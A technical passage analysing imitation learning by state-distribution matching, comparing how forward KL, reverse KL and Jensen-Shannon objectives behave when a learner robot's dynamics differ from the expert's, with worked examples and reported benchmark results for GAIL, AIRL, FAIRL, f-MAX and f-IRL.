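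Demonstrations seldom show whether the expert visits a state rarely or never. If a designer samples 1,000 independent states from an expert that spends 0.01% of its time on the ramp, there is about a 90% chance that none of them is on the ramp. The data would then look the same as if the expert never used it, yet the best x under reverse KL is 0.11 if the expert rarely uses the ramp and 0 if it never does. An estimator that assigns the ramp a density of one in a million gives 0.025. The policy under reverse KL therefore depends on how the estimator handles states it has not seen. The policies under forward KL and JS hardly depend on this in this example.

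### Why the two support failures are not mirror images

Swapping the arguments of a divergence exchanges the costs of the two support failures, so it is tempting to think of them as mirror images. They would be if both distributions could vary. In imitation the expert's distribution is fixed and only the learner's changes, and in the ramp example the divergence is

$$D_f = \underbrace{\rho_\pi(A)\, f\!\left(\frac{0.4}{\rho_\pi(A)}\right) + \rho_\pi(B)\, f\!\left(\frac{0.4}{\rho_\pi(B)}\right)}_{\text{the two rooms}} + \underbrace{f(0)\cdot\frac{x}{3}}_{\text{the ramp}} + \underbrace{f'(\infty)\cdot 0.2}_{\text{the stairs}}.$$

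The stairs term is the same for every policy, so dropping it doesn't change how the policies rank. The ramp term grows with x. If f(0) is infinite, as under reverse KL, dropping the ramp term would hide a real difference between policies, and keeping it ranks every policy that uses the ramp below the one that doesn't.

Forward KL's penalty for never going to B is infinite, but a few visits are enough to make it finite, and the best number of visits depends on how much time the expert spends there. If the expert had spent 1% of its time in B instead of 40%, with the other 39% on the stairs, a learner minimizing forward KL would go to B in only 2.4% of episodes. Reverse KL, by contrast, gives an infinite penalty if the learner spends any time on the ramp.

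Suppose the wheeled robot also has to back onto the foot of the ramp to turn around, so that even an episode in A includes 10% of its time on M. Reverse KL is now infinite for every policy, because none can avoid the ramp. Replacing the expert's zero with a tiny floor ε makes the values finite, but the term ρπ(M)·log(1/ε) dominates them. As ε shrinks, the best policy approaches the one that spends the least time on the ramp, and the expert's proportions in the two rooms matter only for breaking ties. Here the learner would again stay in A. The exception is a state in which every policy spends the same amount of time, such as a fixed start-up posture. That state contributes a constant, so the designer can drop it, as with the stairs under forward KL.

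### A dangerous ramp and an undemonstrated one

The right answer depends on why the expert never used the ramp, which we can't tell from the two distributions alone. The legged robot may have avoided the ramp because forklifts drive there, or it may not have needed the ramp because it could climb the stairs.

Forward KL is the better choice if the ramp is merely undemonstrated and both rooms matter. Suppose A contains the charging dock and B is where the robot delivers parts. A learner that stays in A to avoid the ramp delivers nothing, whereas one trained with forward KL goes to B in half of its episodes. Different dynamics strengthen the case for forward KL, because an expert's absence from a state is weaker evidence against that state when the expert had another route. Ghasemipour and colleagues' argument for mode-seeking is less convincing here, since a trajectory that is unlikely under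 the expert's distribution may be the sensible one for a learner with wheels.

The corresponding weakness is that forward KL does not directly penalize time on the ramp. Ke and colleagues make this point about outlier samples in general. Time on the ramp matters only because it leaves less time for the expert's states, and in this example even that does not change how often the learner goes. If the ramp took up 90% of each trip, the best x would still be 0.50, because lengthening the ramp multiplies the time in B by the same factor for every x. The learner would then spend 45% of its time on the ramp and 5% in B. This would be wasteful if travelling on the ramp uses energy, and dangerous if forklifts use it.

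If one trip up the ramp could wreck the robot, reverse KL is the right choice because it rules out the trip, however much time the expert spent in B. Ke and colleagues' safety argument for reverse KL at the tree assumes a restricted policy class, but on the ramp the same preference follows from the dynamics, even when the learner's policy is unrestricted. This protection requires an expert that never enters the dangerous state. If the legged robot crosses the forklift lane 1% of the time because it is quick enough to dodge, reverse KL allows the slower wheeled robot to cross in 36% of its episodes. And if the ramp is harmless, the learner gives up B with no safety benefit.

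The strongest argument for JS is that neither failure alone determines the best policy. Its value is finite under any dynamics, and a very small amount of expert time on the ramp barely changes its best policy, so the designer doesn't need reliable estimates of very small densities. Unlike forward KL, JS also takes the length of the ramp into account. If the ramp takes up 90% of each trip, the best x under JS falls from 0.46 to about 0.10. This would suit a designer who regards unfamiliar states as moderately bad, but it suits neither extreme case. If there are forklifts on the short ramp, the best policy under JS still spends 15% of its time among them. If the ramp is long but harmless, the learner spends only about 1% of its time in B, even if all the work gets done there.

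An f-divergence cannot distinguish a dangerous ramp from a harmless one if the expert used neither, because u is 0 on both. Suppose two such ramps of equal length lead to B, and forklifts use only one. Forward KL and JS have the same value however the learner divides its trips between the ramps, and reverse KL is infinite if the learner uses either. Minka concludes that no approximation is inherently better and that the choice depends on which properties of the target one wants to preserve. Here the designer also has to judge whether the expert stayed off a ramp because it is dangerous or for some other reason.

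## Analysis of the algorithms: the reward each divergence assigns

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by rewarding it for the states it visits, so a matching algorithm has to turn its divergence into a reward for each state. In some algorithms, this reward corresponds to a different divergence from the one the algorithm is supposed to minimise. Most of the penalties that are infinite in theory become finite in practice.

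### From a divergence to a signal for each state

A state contributes ρπ·f(ρE/ρπ) to the divergence. If the learner spends slightly more time there, the contribution changes at the rate

$$h_f(u) = f(u) - u f'(u),$$

which is the function of u in f-IRL's gradient. Moving a little time from one state to another lowers the divergence if −h_f(u) is higher in the second state. So −h_f(u), the "signal" from here on, is the correct reward for a small change of policy. Its slope is u·f″(u), which is never negative for a convex f. Every f-divergence therefore draws the learner towards states it visits too little, but some do so much more strongly than others.

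Most algorithms estimate u with a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell expert states from learner states. Let D(s) be its estimate of the probability that s came from the expert. If the expert and learner samples are equally large, the best possible D is u/(1 + u), and its log-odds, or logit, equal log u. Ghasemipour and colleagues clip the logit to between −10 and 10, which keeps the estimate of u between 0.000045 and about 22,000.

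| Divergence or algorithm | Reward as a function of u | At u = 0 | As u grows | Range with logits clipped to ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u | 0 | rises like u | 0 to 22,026 |
| Reverse KL | log u | −∞ | rises like log u | −10 to 10 |
| JS (f-IRL's scale) | log((1 + u)/2) | −0.69 | rises like log u | −0.69 to 9.3 |
| Squared Hellinger | √u − 1 | −1 | rises like √u | −0.99 to 147 |
| Total variation | −½ if u < 1, ½ if u > 1 | −½ | stays at ½ | −½ to ½ |
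| GAIL's reward, log D | log(u/(1 + u)) | −∞ | approaches 0 | −10 to 0 |
| FAIRL's reward | −u log u | 0 | falls to −∞ | −220,265 to 0.37 |

The first five rows give signals, omitting a constant of −1 for reverse KL. The last two give rewards that particular algorithms use, and neither reward is the signal of its associated divergence.

At u = 0 the signal is −f(0), the penalty that determined the results on the ramp. In a state the learner visits far less often than the expert does, with u = 100, the signal is 100 under forward KL, 4.6 under reverse KL and 3.9 under JS. A few such states can therefore dominate training under forward KL. JS behaves like reverse KL at large u, where its signal is close to log u − 0.69, and like forward KL at small u, where its signal is close to u − 0.69, which is why its best policy on the short ramp was so close to forward KL's.

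Adding a constant to the reward makes no difference if all episodes have the same length. But if an episode ends when the robot falls, an always-negative reward such as log D can encourage an early fall, while an always-positive reward such as u favours staying upright. The choice of constant would matter particularly for a damaged robot that falls often.

### Whose samples the algorithms use

SMM requires a formula for the expert's density, whereas the other algorithms can work from samples of expert states. In *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) fit a density model q to the states the learner has visited so far, then train the policy on the reward log ρE(s) − log q(s). A state's reward falls as the learner visits it more. The two steps amount to a game between the policy and the density model, and they can cycle if each is trained only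 against the other's latest version. In a small gridworld, both kept swinging between the left and right halves.

Lee and colleagues prevent this with fictitious play, in which the policy and the density model each respond to the average of the other's past versions. In their larger experiments, they use only the latest density model, which is still fitted to the accumulated states. The final policy picks one of the past policies at random at the start of each episode. Since this averages their state marginals, SMM can produce a mixture such as going up the ramp in a third of episodes, even when no fixed reward has that mixture as its only optimum.

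Their equivalence to reverse KL assumes that the density model can represent the state marginal of every policy. If it can't, the expected reward is

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E) + \mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, q),$$

so the policy also gains by visiting states in a pattern that the density model fits badly. Lee and colleagues do not require the target to be achievable. In their experiments the target is proportional to the exponential of a given reward, which makes it positive wherever that reward is finite. The designer thus sets the small densities that matter so much under reverse KL, instead of estimating them from demonstrations.

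f-MAX needs samples from both expert and learner. A network T is trained to maximise its average over expert samples minus the average of f\*(T) over learner samples, where f\*(t) is the largest value of ut − f(u) over all u. The best T is f′(u). With T held fixed, the policy then trains on f\*(T) as its reward, and the two steps alternate. At the best T this reward is

$$f^*(f'(u)) = u f'(u) - f(u) = -h_f(u),$$

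so f-MAX and f-IRL use the same signal. Ghasemipour and colleagues mostly match state-action pairs, but they also give a version for states alone, which is the relevant one here.

f-IRL uses the signal to adjust a reward network r_θ, where θ stands for the network's parameters. In each round it trains a maximum-entropy policy on the current reward, which adds a bonus for random actions with weight α. It then estimates u, using a discriminator if it has expert samples or a density model of the learner's states if it has the expert's density. For episodes of T steps, the gradient is

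$$\nabla_\theta D_f = \frac{1}{\alpha T}\,\mathrm{cov}_{\tau \sim \pi}\!\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_f(u(s_t)),\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\right),$$

where the covariance is over the learner's own trajectories τ. A state's reward goes up if the trajectories that visit it collect more total signal than the others.

In the ramp example with three-step episodes, a trip to room B spends one step on the ramp M and two in B. If the learner currently goes to B in 20% of episodes, the signal under forward KL is 0.5 in A, 0 on the ramp and 3 in B, so an episode in A collects 1.5 and a trip to B collects 6. With a separate reward for each state, f-IRL then lowers the reward for A and raises the rewards for B and the ramp, with the ramp's rising half as fast as B's. The ramp's reward rises because the ramp leads to B, even though the expert never used it. Forward KL's advantage on a harmless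 ramp can become a problem if the reward is reused, because a new robot that can reach the ramp but not B would prefer the ramp to A.

This gradient, which Ni and colleagues call exact, is exact only if the dynamics are deterministic. Their formula weights each trajectory by the exponential of its reward. With random transitions, this weighting would also make lucky outcomes more likely, which no policy can do.

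### Whether forward KL gives a signal

Forward KL gives f-MAX a signal to train the policy, although Ghasemipour and colleagues exclude it, while using f-MAX for most other divergences, because they conclude that there is "no signal". They argue that the reward is u, whose average over the learner's states is always 1. This is correct if the learner visits every expert state and the reward is recomputed after each change of policy, but f-MAX freezes the reward during the policy step. Suppose the expert splits its time equally between A and B, and the learner spends 40% in A and 60% in B. The frozen reward is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 in A and 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 in B. The current policy averages 1, but a policy that divided its time equally would average 1.04, so the learner gains by moving towards A, as it should. f-IRL uses the same signal for forward KL, and Ni and colleagues trained successful policies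 with it.

When the dynamics differ, even the average of u is no longer constant, because it equals the share of the expert's time spent in states the learner visits. In the ramp example, the average is 0.4 for a learner that stays in A and 0.8 for one that visits both rooms.

For any reward r(u), the gradient is r(u) if the reward is frozen and r(u) − u·r′(u) if u is recomputed as the policy changes. For reverse KL, the reward is log u and recomputing gives log u − 1, which differs from the frozen gradient only by a constant. For forward KL, the reward is u and recomputing gives 0, which explains why the problem seemed real. f-MAX requires the frozen gradient, which is correct for forward KL.

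One practical weakness of forward KL is that its signal is nearly zero wherever u is small. If a poor policy spends almost all its time far from the expert, the discriminator might assign logits of −8 and −3 to two places, the second closer to the expert's behaviour. The rewards there are 0.0003 and 0.05 under forward KL, but −8 and −3 under reverse KL. JS is as flat as forward KL. Under either, the two rewards differ by only about 0.05, which noise can easily hide.

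### FAIRL's reward and partial coverage

FAIRL is the replacement for f-MAX that Ghasemipour and colleagues propose for forward KL. It keeps the ordinary discriminator but uses −u log u as the reward. They show that the average of this reward over the learner's states is minus the forward KL:

$$\sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\,\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)}\log\frac{\rho_\pi(s)}{\rho_E(s)} = \sum_s \rho_E(s)\log\frac{\rho_\pi(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

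The sum on the left covers only the states the learner visits, so the equation holds only if the learner visits every expert state. Suppose instead that the learner visits only some of these states, which account for a fraction a of the expert's time, and divides its time among them in the same proportions as the expert. Then u = a in every state it visits, and FAIRL's average reward is a·log(1/a). This is 0 for perfect imitation (a = 1) but 0.37 when a = 0.37. The objective therefore gives a higher reward to partial coverage, which forward KL is supposed to penalise.

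The same thing happens with unreachable states. In the earlier example, where the expert spends 30% of its time in the unreachable state C, the best match q has an average FAIRL reward of 0.25, while a learner that always stays in A averages 0.37. If that learner visits B once in a thousand steps, its average drops to −1.34, because B's reward is very negative when visits are that rare. A learner that never visits B therefore scores higher under FAIRL's objective than one that visits it rarely.

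Freezing the reward also gives FAIRL the wrong gradient. In the example where the learner spends 40% of its time in A and 60% in B, FAIRL's reward is −0.28 in A and 0.15 in B, so the learner gains by spending even more time in B, which it already visits too much. Getting the correct gradient, u, requires recomputing the reward as the policy changes, which an ordinary policy step does not do. FAIRL thus has the right average reward but the wrong gradient when the reward is frozen, the reverse of f-MAX with forward KL.

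Ghasemipour and colleagues noticed that this reward favours states where the expert has slightly less mass than the learner, barely penalises states where the expert has much less, and severely penalises states where the expert has more. They interpret this as the learner covering the expert's distribution from the outside inwards.

FAIRL nevertheless did well on locomotion benchmarks. A likely reason is that −u log u rises with u until u reaches 0.37. With few demonstrations and many state dimensions, a discriminator can usually identify the learner's states with some confidence, which keeps u below 0.37, where the reward increases with u as it should. If so, FAIRL's benchmark scores are weak evidence about forward KL. FAIRL should have trouble when the learner gets close to the expert in some states while neglecting others, which different dynamics can force it to do.

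### GAIL, AIRL and the divergences attached to them

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from Ho and Ermon (2016), is usually classified as minimising JS. The reward for JS is −log(1 − D), up to a constant. Ghasemipour and colleagues, however, describe GAIL's policy as maximising log D. Both rewards rise with u, but log D goes to −∞ in a state the expert never visits. It is the reward for a different f-divergence, with generator (1 + u)·log((1 + u)/(2u)), which equals twice the KL divergence from the midpoint of the two distributions to ρE. Like reverse KL, this divergence is infinite whenever the learner enters a state the expert never visits.

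In the ramp example, the best policy under JS goes to B in 46% of episodes, but a learner with log D as its reward never does, even with clipped logits, because the reward is −10 on the ramp and at most 0 in B. A designer who chooses JS because it tolerates unavoidable states should therefore check which of the two rewards the code uses.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from Fu and colleagues, trains the policy on log D − log(1 − D), which equals log u for the best discriminator. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that AIRL minimises reverse KL between state-action distributions. Ni and colleagues disagree, because AIRL does not use an ordinary classifier. Its discriminator has the form

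$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{g(s,a)}}{e^{g(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where g is meant to be a stationary reward. To equal the best classifier, e^g would have to be u·π(a | s). Then g would change with the current policy, so it couldn't be a stationary reward. They also argue that AIRL's gradient matches the maximum-likelihood gradient it is meant to reproduce only once the policy has reached the expert's.

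This objection is convincing about the learned reward but less so about the policy. If g is flexible enough to reach the optimum in every round, the policy still trains on g − log π = log u, which is the reverse KL signal. AIRL can combine this signal with a stationary reward only when learner and expert match, which different dynamics may prevent. If g depends only on the state, as in Ni and colleagues' comparison, it generally can't equal log u + log π(a | s), so the reverse KL claim fails too. Gupta (2021), in *Adaptive and Efficient Models for Intent Recognition*, still writes that AIRL can be shown to minimise reverse KL between state distributions, although he co-wrote f-IRL.

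### What clipping does to an infinite penalty

Under reverse KL, the ramp has a reward of −∞, so the learner never uses it. Clipping the logits to ±10 raises that reward to −10. A trip to B spends a third of its time on the ramp, so the ramp lowers the trip's average reward by 3.3, and the reward at B can make up for this if the learner visits B rarely enough. The two kinds of episode have equal average rewards when the learner goes to B in about 1.6% of episodes, or about 15% if the logits are clipped to ±5. Under reverse KL, a clipping range chosen for numerical stability therefore also sets the penalty for entering a forbidden state.

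Clipping barely affects JS or forward KL on the ramp, because their signals there are already finite. At high logits, it caps the forward KL reward at 22,026, which would otherwise be unbounded. On the ramp, this cap would apply only if the learner spent less than about 0.002% of its time in B. FAIRL is much more exposed to extreme rewards, since a single visit to a state with a logit of 10 gives a reward of about −220,000.

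*Imitation with Neural Density Models* (Kim, Jindal and colleagues) points out that adversarial methods work with a bound on the divergence. For reverse KL, the bound is tight only when the discriminator equals the true log density ratio up to a constant. On the ramp this ratio is infinite, so a clipped discriminator cannot reach it and underestimates the divergence. An estimate of reverse KL that averages the negative logit over learner states can never exceed 10, even when the true value is infinite.

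### Rewards at states the learner cannot reach

Suppose a designer trains a reward in the learner's dynamics and later reuses it for a robot that can reach C. The reward that C gets depends mostly on whether the training algorithm uses expert trajectories directly.

f-IRL's exact gradient uses only the learner's trajectories. None of them visits C, so if every state has its own separate reward, C's reward never moves from its starting value. With a neural network it does move, but only because changes at other states spill over.

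Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL), from Ziebart and colleagues (2008), instead adjusts the reward to make the expert's trajectories as likely as possible. If each state has its own reward, each update changes that reward in proportion to ρE(s) − ρπ(s). At C this difference is always 0.3 because the learner can never reach C, so C's reward rises without limit unless it is constrained. Ni and colleagues clamp the reward network's output to ±10 in their robot-arm experiments and use weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights, in their locomotion experiments. A clamp stops the growth, but the rewards of all expert states the learner can't reach can eventually hit the same maximum, whether the expert spends 30% of its time there or 0.1%.

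MaxEnt IRL behaves differently at C if the expert is given as a density. Ni and colleagues then replace the average over expert samples with an average over learner samples weighted by u. The learner has no samples from C, so C is not included in the average and the reward there stays at its initial value.

For high-dimensional tasks, Ni and colleagues also change f-IRL's gradient. They compute the covariance over an equal mixture of learner and expert trajectories, because the learner's trajectories alone give little guidance when they are far from the expert's. They note that the modified gradient becomes unbiased at convergence, when the two trajectory distributions match, but the distributions never match if C is unreachable.

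A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Each episode consists of one state, which the learner chooses from A, B and D, where D is the fallen posture that the expert never adopts. Each state has its own reward, α is 1, and the updates are small, plain gradient steps. The second column below gives the push on C's reward when the learner is at q, the best match. The third gives the share of time the learner eventually spends in D.

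| Update rule | Push on C's reward at q | Eventual share of time in D |
|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, exact gradient, any KL direction or JS | 0 | 0% |
| MaxEnt IRL with expert samples | 0.30 | 10% |
| MaxEnt IRL with expert density | 0 | 10% |
| f-IRL, mixed gradient, reverse KL | 1.3 | 8% |
| f-IRL, mixed gradient, JS | 1.2 | 40% |
| f-IRL, mixed gradient, forward KL | 2,808 | 57% |

Only the exact gradient finds q. MaxEnt IRL cannot match the expert's time in C, so it spreads the missing 30% equally over A, B and D. The mixed rows assume logits clipped to ±10. Under the mixed gradient, the expert's visits to C have such a high signal that every state the learner can reach scores low by comparison. With forward KL, the reward of each reachable state then falls roughly in proportion to how often the expert and learner together visit it. D's reward falls slowest because the expert never goes there,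 so the learner ends up in D more than half the time. Reverse KL limits the time in D because its signal there is −10.

A reward network trained with an adaptive optimiser won't follow these steps exactly, and longer episodes would change the numbers. Exact f-IRL has the same best match for every divergence here, but with the practical modification the results depend strongly on the divergence. A designer who expects unreachable states should use the exact gradient where possible, or remove the expert trajectories that pass through those states before training.

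Suppose a new robot that can reach C is given the learned reward. If exact f-IRL started with all rewards at 0 and stopped when the first learner spent 1% of its time in D, the new robot would spend about 12% of its time in C, compared with the expert's 30%. If C's reward had started at 3, the new robot would spend about 73% of its time there. Training provides no basis for choosing between these starting values. MaxEnt IRL with expert samples predictably makes C's reward too high. The gap between C's reward and the others keeps growing, so after long training the new robot would spend almost all its time in C. The disabled-ant transfer avoids both problems because Ni and colleagues learned that reward on the healthy body, which could reach the expert's states.

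Reverse KL can avoid this problem because its signal is log ρE(s) − log ρπ(s), and only the second term depends on the learner. Kim and colleagues estimate the expert's log density once, from demonstrations, and use it as a fixed reward together with a bonus for visiting a wide range of state-action pairs. A state-only version would give C a meaningful reward even if the first learner could not reach it. The bonus is still necessary because a policy trained on the log density alone settles on the target's most likely states, as Lee and colleagues note. Kim and colleagues' bonus also assumes deterministic dynamics in which different actions always lead to different next states. A robot with a dead motor violates this assumption, since commands that differ only in that motor's input have the same effect.

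### Smoothing across the gap

The calculations with separate states don't account for estimators blurring nearby states together. When Ni and colleagues supply the expert's density, they estimate the learner's density by placing a small bump, or kernel, around each of 30,000 sampled states. In the robot-arm task, the kernel has a bandwidth of 0.02, about a tenth of the arm's reach of 0.21. At a straight edge of the reachable region, about half of each bump falls outside, so the estimated density there is about half its true value and u is twice as large. This adds 0.69 to the reverse KL signal and doubles the forward KL signal. Both changes draw the learner to the edge, whether or not the expert visits states beyond it.

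A neural discriminator smooths differently. Its logit usually changes gradually between nearby states, and Ghasemipour and colleagues add a gradient penalty that discourages steep changes. If the expert often visits states just beyond those the learner can reach, the logit is high there and stays fairly high at the nearest reachable states, which pulls the learner towards that boundary. Likewise, a non-expert state close to the expert's states gets a milder penalty than one far away. The reward therefore depends partly on the distance between states, which f-divergences do not measure.

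In the earlier case of a robot that cannot reach any of the expert's speeds, the f-divergences themselves give no guidance, but a smooth discriminator will probably give higher logits to higher speeds, so the robot learns to drive as fast as it can. Reverse KL uses these logits directly as rewards, while forward KL and JS assign nearly equal rewards to very negative logits. But the guidance comes from the network's smoothness, and a discriminator trained to separate expert from learner perfectly could give every slow state the same clipped logit of −10.

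Comparing divergences can therefore also mean comparing amounts of smoothing. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that their reverse KL method and FAIRL needed very different settings, and searched separate ranges for each. They tried gradient penalty weights from 2 to 16 for reverse KL and from 0.01 to 0.5 for FAIRL, and reward scaling factors from 2 to 16 for reverse KL and from 64 to 256 for FAIRL. Separate tuning is fair to both methods, but FAIRL's discriminator always had a weaker smoothness penalty, so a difference in their scores cannot be attributed to the divergence alone.

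## Experiments with the same dynamics, and with hand-written targets

On standard simulated tasks where expert and learner have the same dynamics, the main comparisons give no reliable ranking of forward KL, reverse KL and JS. This is expected in theory, because the learner can in principle reproduce the expert's state distribution, and a policy that does so makes every divergence zero. Scores still vary with the tuning, the random seed and the algorithm, so a difference measured under new dynamics has to be larger than this variation before it can be attributed to the divergence. Hand-written targets can include states that the learner cannot reach, even when the dynamics have not changed, because nobody has to demonstrate them.

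### Forward and reverse KL in f-MAX

Ghasemipour and colleagues asked why adversarial imitation does so much better than behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to copy the expert's action in each demonstrated state. One possible reason is that adversarial methods also match the expert's states. Another is that behavioural cloning minimises a forward KL between action distributions, while the adversarial methods use more mode-seeking divergences. To separate the two explanations, they designed FAIRL, which matches states while minimising forward KL.

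Ghasemipour and colleagues tested behavioural cloning, AIRL and FAIRL on four bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator: HalfCheetah, Ant, Walker and Hopper. Their AIRL uses an ordinary classifier, so it does minimise reverse KL. They gave each method 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations, keeping every twentieth step, and ran it with three random seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the return (total reward under the task's true reward function) for Ant and Walker. "Most likely action" means that the policy always took the action with the highest probability density.

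| Body, demonstrations | Cloning, most likely action | AIRL, most likely action | FAIRL, most likely action | AIRL, sampled actions | FAIRL, sampled actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 4 | 82 ± 124 | 6,024 ± 155 | 6,607 ± 139 | 4,598 ± 65 | 5,525 ± 287 |
| Ant, 16 | 258 ± 292 | 5,811 ± 208 | 6,267 ± 312 | 5,027 ± 287 | 5,473 ± 73 |
| Ant, 32 | 147 ± 59 | 5,984 ± 58 | 6,365 ± 128 | 4,406 ± 506 | 5,442 ± 147 |
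| Walker, 4 | 1,804 ± 1,286 | 3,979 ± 323 | 4,297 ± 71 | 3,846 ± 319 | 4,225 ± 34 |
| Walker, 16 | 656 ± 72 | 4,499 ± 68 | 4,824 ± 3 | 4,355 ± 92 | 4,778 ± 13 |
| Walker, 32 | 726 ± 33 | 4,433 ± 166 | 4,807 ± 6 | 4,284 ± 218 | 4,764 ± 28 |

FAIRL beats AIRL in every row. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two are within 2% of each other when they take their most likely action, but FAIRL is also ahead when they sample actions. These results appear to favor forward KL, and most of the gaps on Ant and Walker are too large to be explained by noise across three seeds.

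Tuning could explain these results, though. For each body and number of demonstrations, Ghasemipour and colleagues tried 16 settings per method, from the two separate grids described earlier, and kept the best. They report that with enough tuning either method can beat the other. On Ant, in a search with one seed per setting, AIRL did well over a wider range of settings than FAIRL. They also scored each run at the checkpoint with the highest true return, which someone with only demonstrations could not compute.

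The gap with sampled actions may have a separate cause. On Hopper with 16 demonstrations, sampling actions lowers AIRL's score from 3,417 to 2,530 but FAIRL's only from 3,429 to 3,335, so AIRL's policies were noisier. A policy's noise depends on the size of its reward relative to the bonus for random actions, and the reward scale was one of the two settings that differed between the grids.

Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that matching states explains most of the advantage over behavioural cloning. They leave open whether mode-seeking helps, and say that settling this would require experts with several distinct modes of behaviour. The first conclusion depends on FAIRL minimising forward KL, which is doubtful because its frozen reward can push the policy in the wrong direction. However, results from f-IRL independently support it. The forward KL version of f-IRL earns 82% of the expert's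 return on Ant from a single demonstration, while behavioural cloning earns nothing.

### Three divergences in one algorithm

The comparison in f-IRL is better controlled because forward KL, reverse KL and JS differ only in the function of the density ratio that enters the gradient. Ni and colleagues list one set of hyperparameters for all four bodies, apart from a larger reward network for Ant. They gave each method 1, 4 or 16 expert trajectories, again with three seeds.

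On three of the bodies, the divergences are practically indistinguishable. All three divergences reach between 0.90 and 0.94 of the expert's return on Hopper, between 0.85 and 0.92 on Walker and between 0.93 and 0.98 on HalfCheetah. The largest gap between divergences given the same number of trajectories is 0.05, on Walker with 16 trajectories, where the standard deviations are around 0.10 to 0.11.

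Ant is the exception. The table gives each method's return as a share of the expert's, with the raw return and its standard deviation in brackets. It includes MaxEnt IRL, which minimises forward KL between distributions over whole trajectories.

| Expert trajectories | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS | MaxEnt IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 (4,860 ± 303) | 0.63 (3,707 ± 2,278) | 0.77 (4,590 ± 1,091) | 0.54 (3,179 ± 2,721) |
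| 4 | 0.83 (4,862 ± 452) | 0.82 (4,815 ± 376) | 0.81 (4,745 ± 349) | 0.71 (4,171 ± 1,912) |
| 16 | 0.84 (4,971 ± 287) | 0.81 (4,814 ± 362) | 0.73 (4,342 ± 1,297) | 0.81 (4,785 ± 482) |

With one trajectory, reverse KL's mean is 1,153 lower than forward KL's, but the gap may come from one failed run. Reverse KL's standard deviation is 2,278, and two runs at a little over 5,000 and a third at 1,000 or less would produce roughly that mean and spread. If the standard deviations describe the variation between seeds, the gap has a standard error of about 1,330, though this is only a rough check because they also include variation over the last tenth of training. One failure in three runs may be a sign that reverse KL is less stable when data are scarce, or it may be bad luck.

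Two other entries suggest that reverse KL's poor result with one trajectory was due to chance. MaxEnt IRL, which uses a forward KL, has an even lower mean and a wider spread with one trajectory. JS does worse with 16 trajectories than with 4, although more data should not hurt. Still, reverse KL's worst result came with the fewest demonstrations, which does not fit well with the hypothesis that mode-seeking helps most when demonstrations are few.

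The choice of algorithm mattered far more than the choice of divergence. Ni and colleagues also ran f-MAX with reverse KL, using states alone. On Walker it reached between 0.47 and 0.49 of the expert's return, compared with 0.85 to 0.90 for f-IRL with the same divergence. They found f-MAX extremely sensitive to its settings. It needed normalised observations on three of the bodies but failed with them on HalfCheetah. Their separate AIRL baseline, which has the original special discriminator, scored about −55 on Ant, while the method labelled "AIRL" in the other paper scored about 6,000. Neither score is much evidence about reverse KL.

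The f-IRL scores also come from only approximate minimisation of the three divergences, because for these tasks the algorithm uses the modified gradient that mixes in expert trajectories. That gradient is biased until learner and expert match, and they probably don't match on Ant, where the learner reaches about 80% of the expert's return.

To check whether the learned rewards were stationary, Ni and colleagues trained new policies on them from scratch in the same dynamics. The new policies earned 0.93 times the expert's return on Hopper, 0.88 on Walker, 1.02 on HalfCheetah and 0.82 on Ant. These figures are averages over forward KL, reverse KL and JS, so they don't show which divergence yields the most reusable reward. That gap matters for transfer, because a reward carried into new dynamics must still work when a new policy is trained on it.

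Choosing a checkpoint without the true reward adds another source of variation. Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*, ran f-IRL as a baseline on a different simulator and kept the policy with the lowest estimated JS divergence over ten epochs. The returns of the chosen policies varied widely. When they selected policies by true reward instead, their own method lost much of its advantage over the baselines. They did not compare divergences within f-IRL, but their result suggests that a low estimated divergence may not identify a good policy, even when a perfect match exists.

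### The case for reverse KL with several modes

Ke and colleagues test experts with several modes, which the locomotion tasks lack. Their smallest test is a one-step choice between actions a, b and c. The expert chooses a and b equally often and never chooses c. The learner has only three policies: A always chooses a, B always chooses b, and M chooses a and b with probability ε₀ each and c otherwise.

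Ke and colleagues compute the divergence of every policy exactly, so neither estimation nor training can affect the answer. Reverse KL selects A or B, and forward KL selects M. JS falls between them and selects M in the example they highlight. The formulas are simple enough to locate the switch:

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | ∞ | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.216 |
| M | log(1/(2ε₀)) | ∞ if ε₀ < ½ | below 0.216 only if ε₀ > ¼ |

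Forward KL prefers M however small ε₀ is. At ε₀ = 0.01, M chooses the forbidden action c 98% of the time, but its forward KL is 3.9 and A's is infinite. JS switches to M when M chooses c less than half the time. If c means driving into a tree, JS can therefore prefer a policy that crashes nearly half the time to one that never crashes but only turns one way.

In Ke and colleagues' second test, a 3 × 3 grid, the expert takes two routes from the start to the goal and the learner should avoid the centre square. Both the learner's control and the transitions are noisy. They again enumerate every policy in the class. Minimizing reverse KL gives a policy that follows one of the expert's routes, whereas minimizing forward KL or JS gives one that interpolates between them. When they replace enumeration with policy-gradient training, reverse KL still leads to a single mode in both tests, and forward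 KL and JS do not.

This is good evidence that reverse KL fails more safely when the policy class is too narrow, but weaker evidence about what happens when the dynamics differ. In the three-action test, a learner that chose between A and B at random with equal probability would match the expert exactly, so all three divergences would be zero. The learner interpolates only because the experiment excludes that random policy from the policy class, and no change of dynamics would exclude it.

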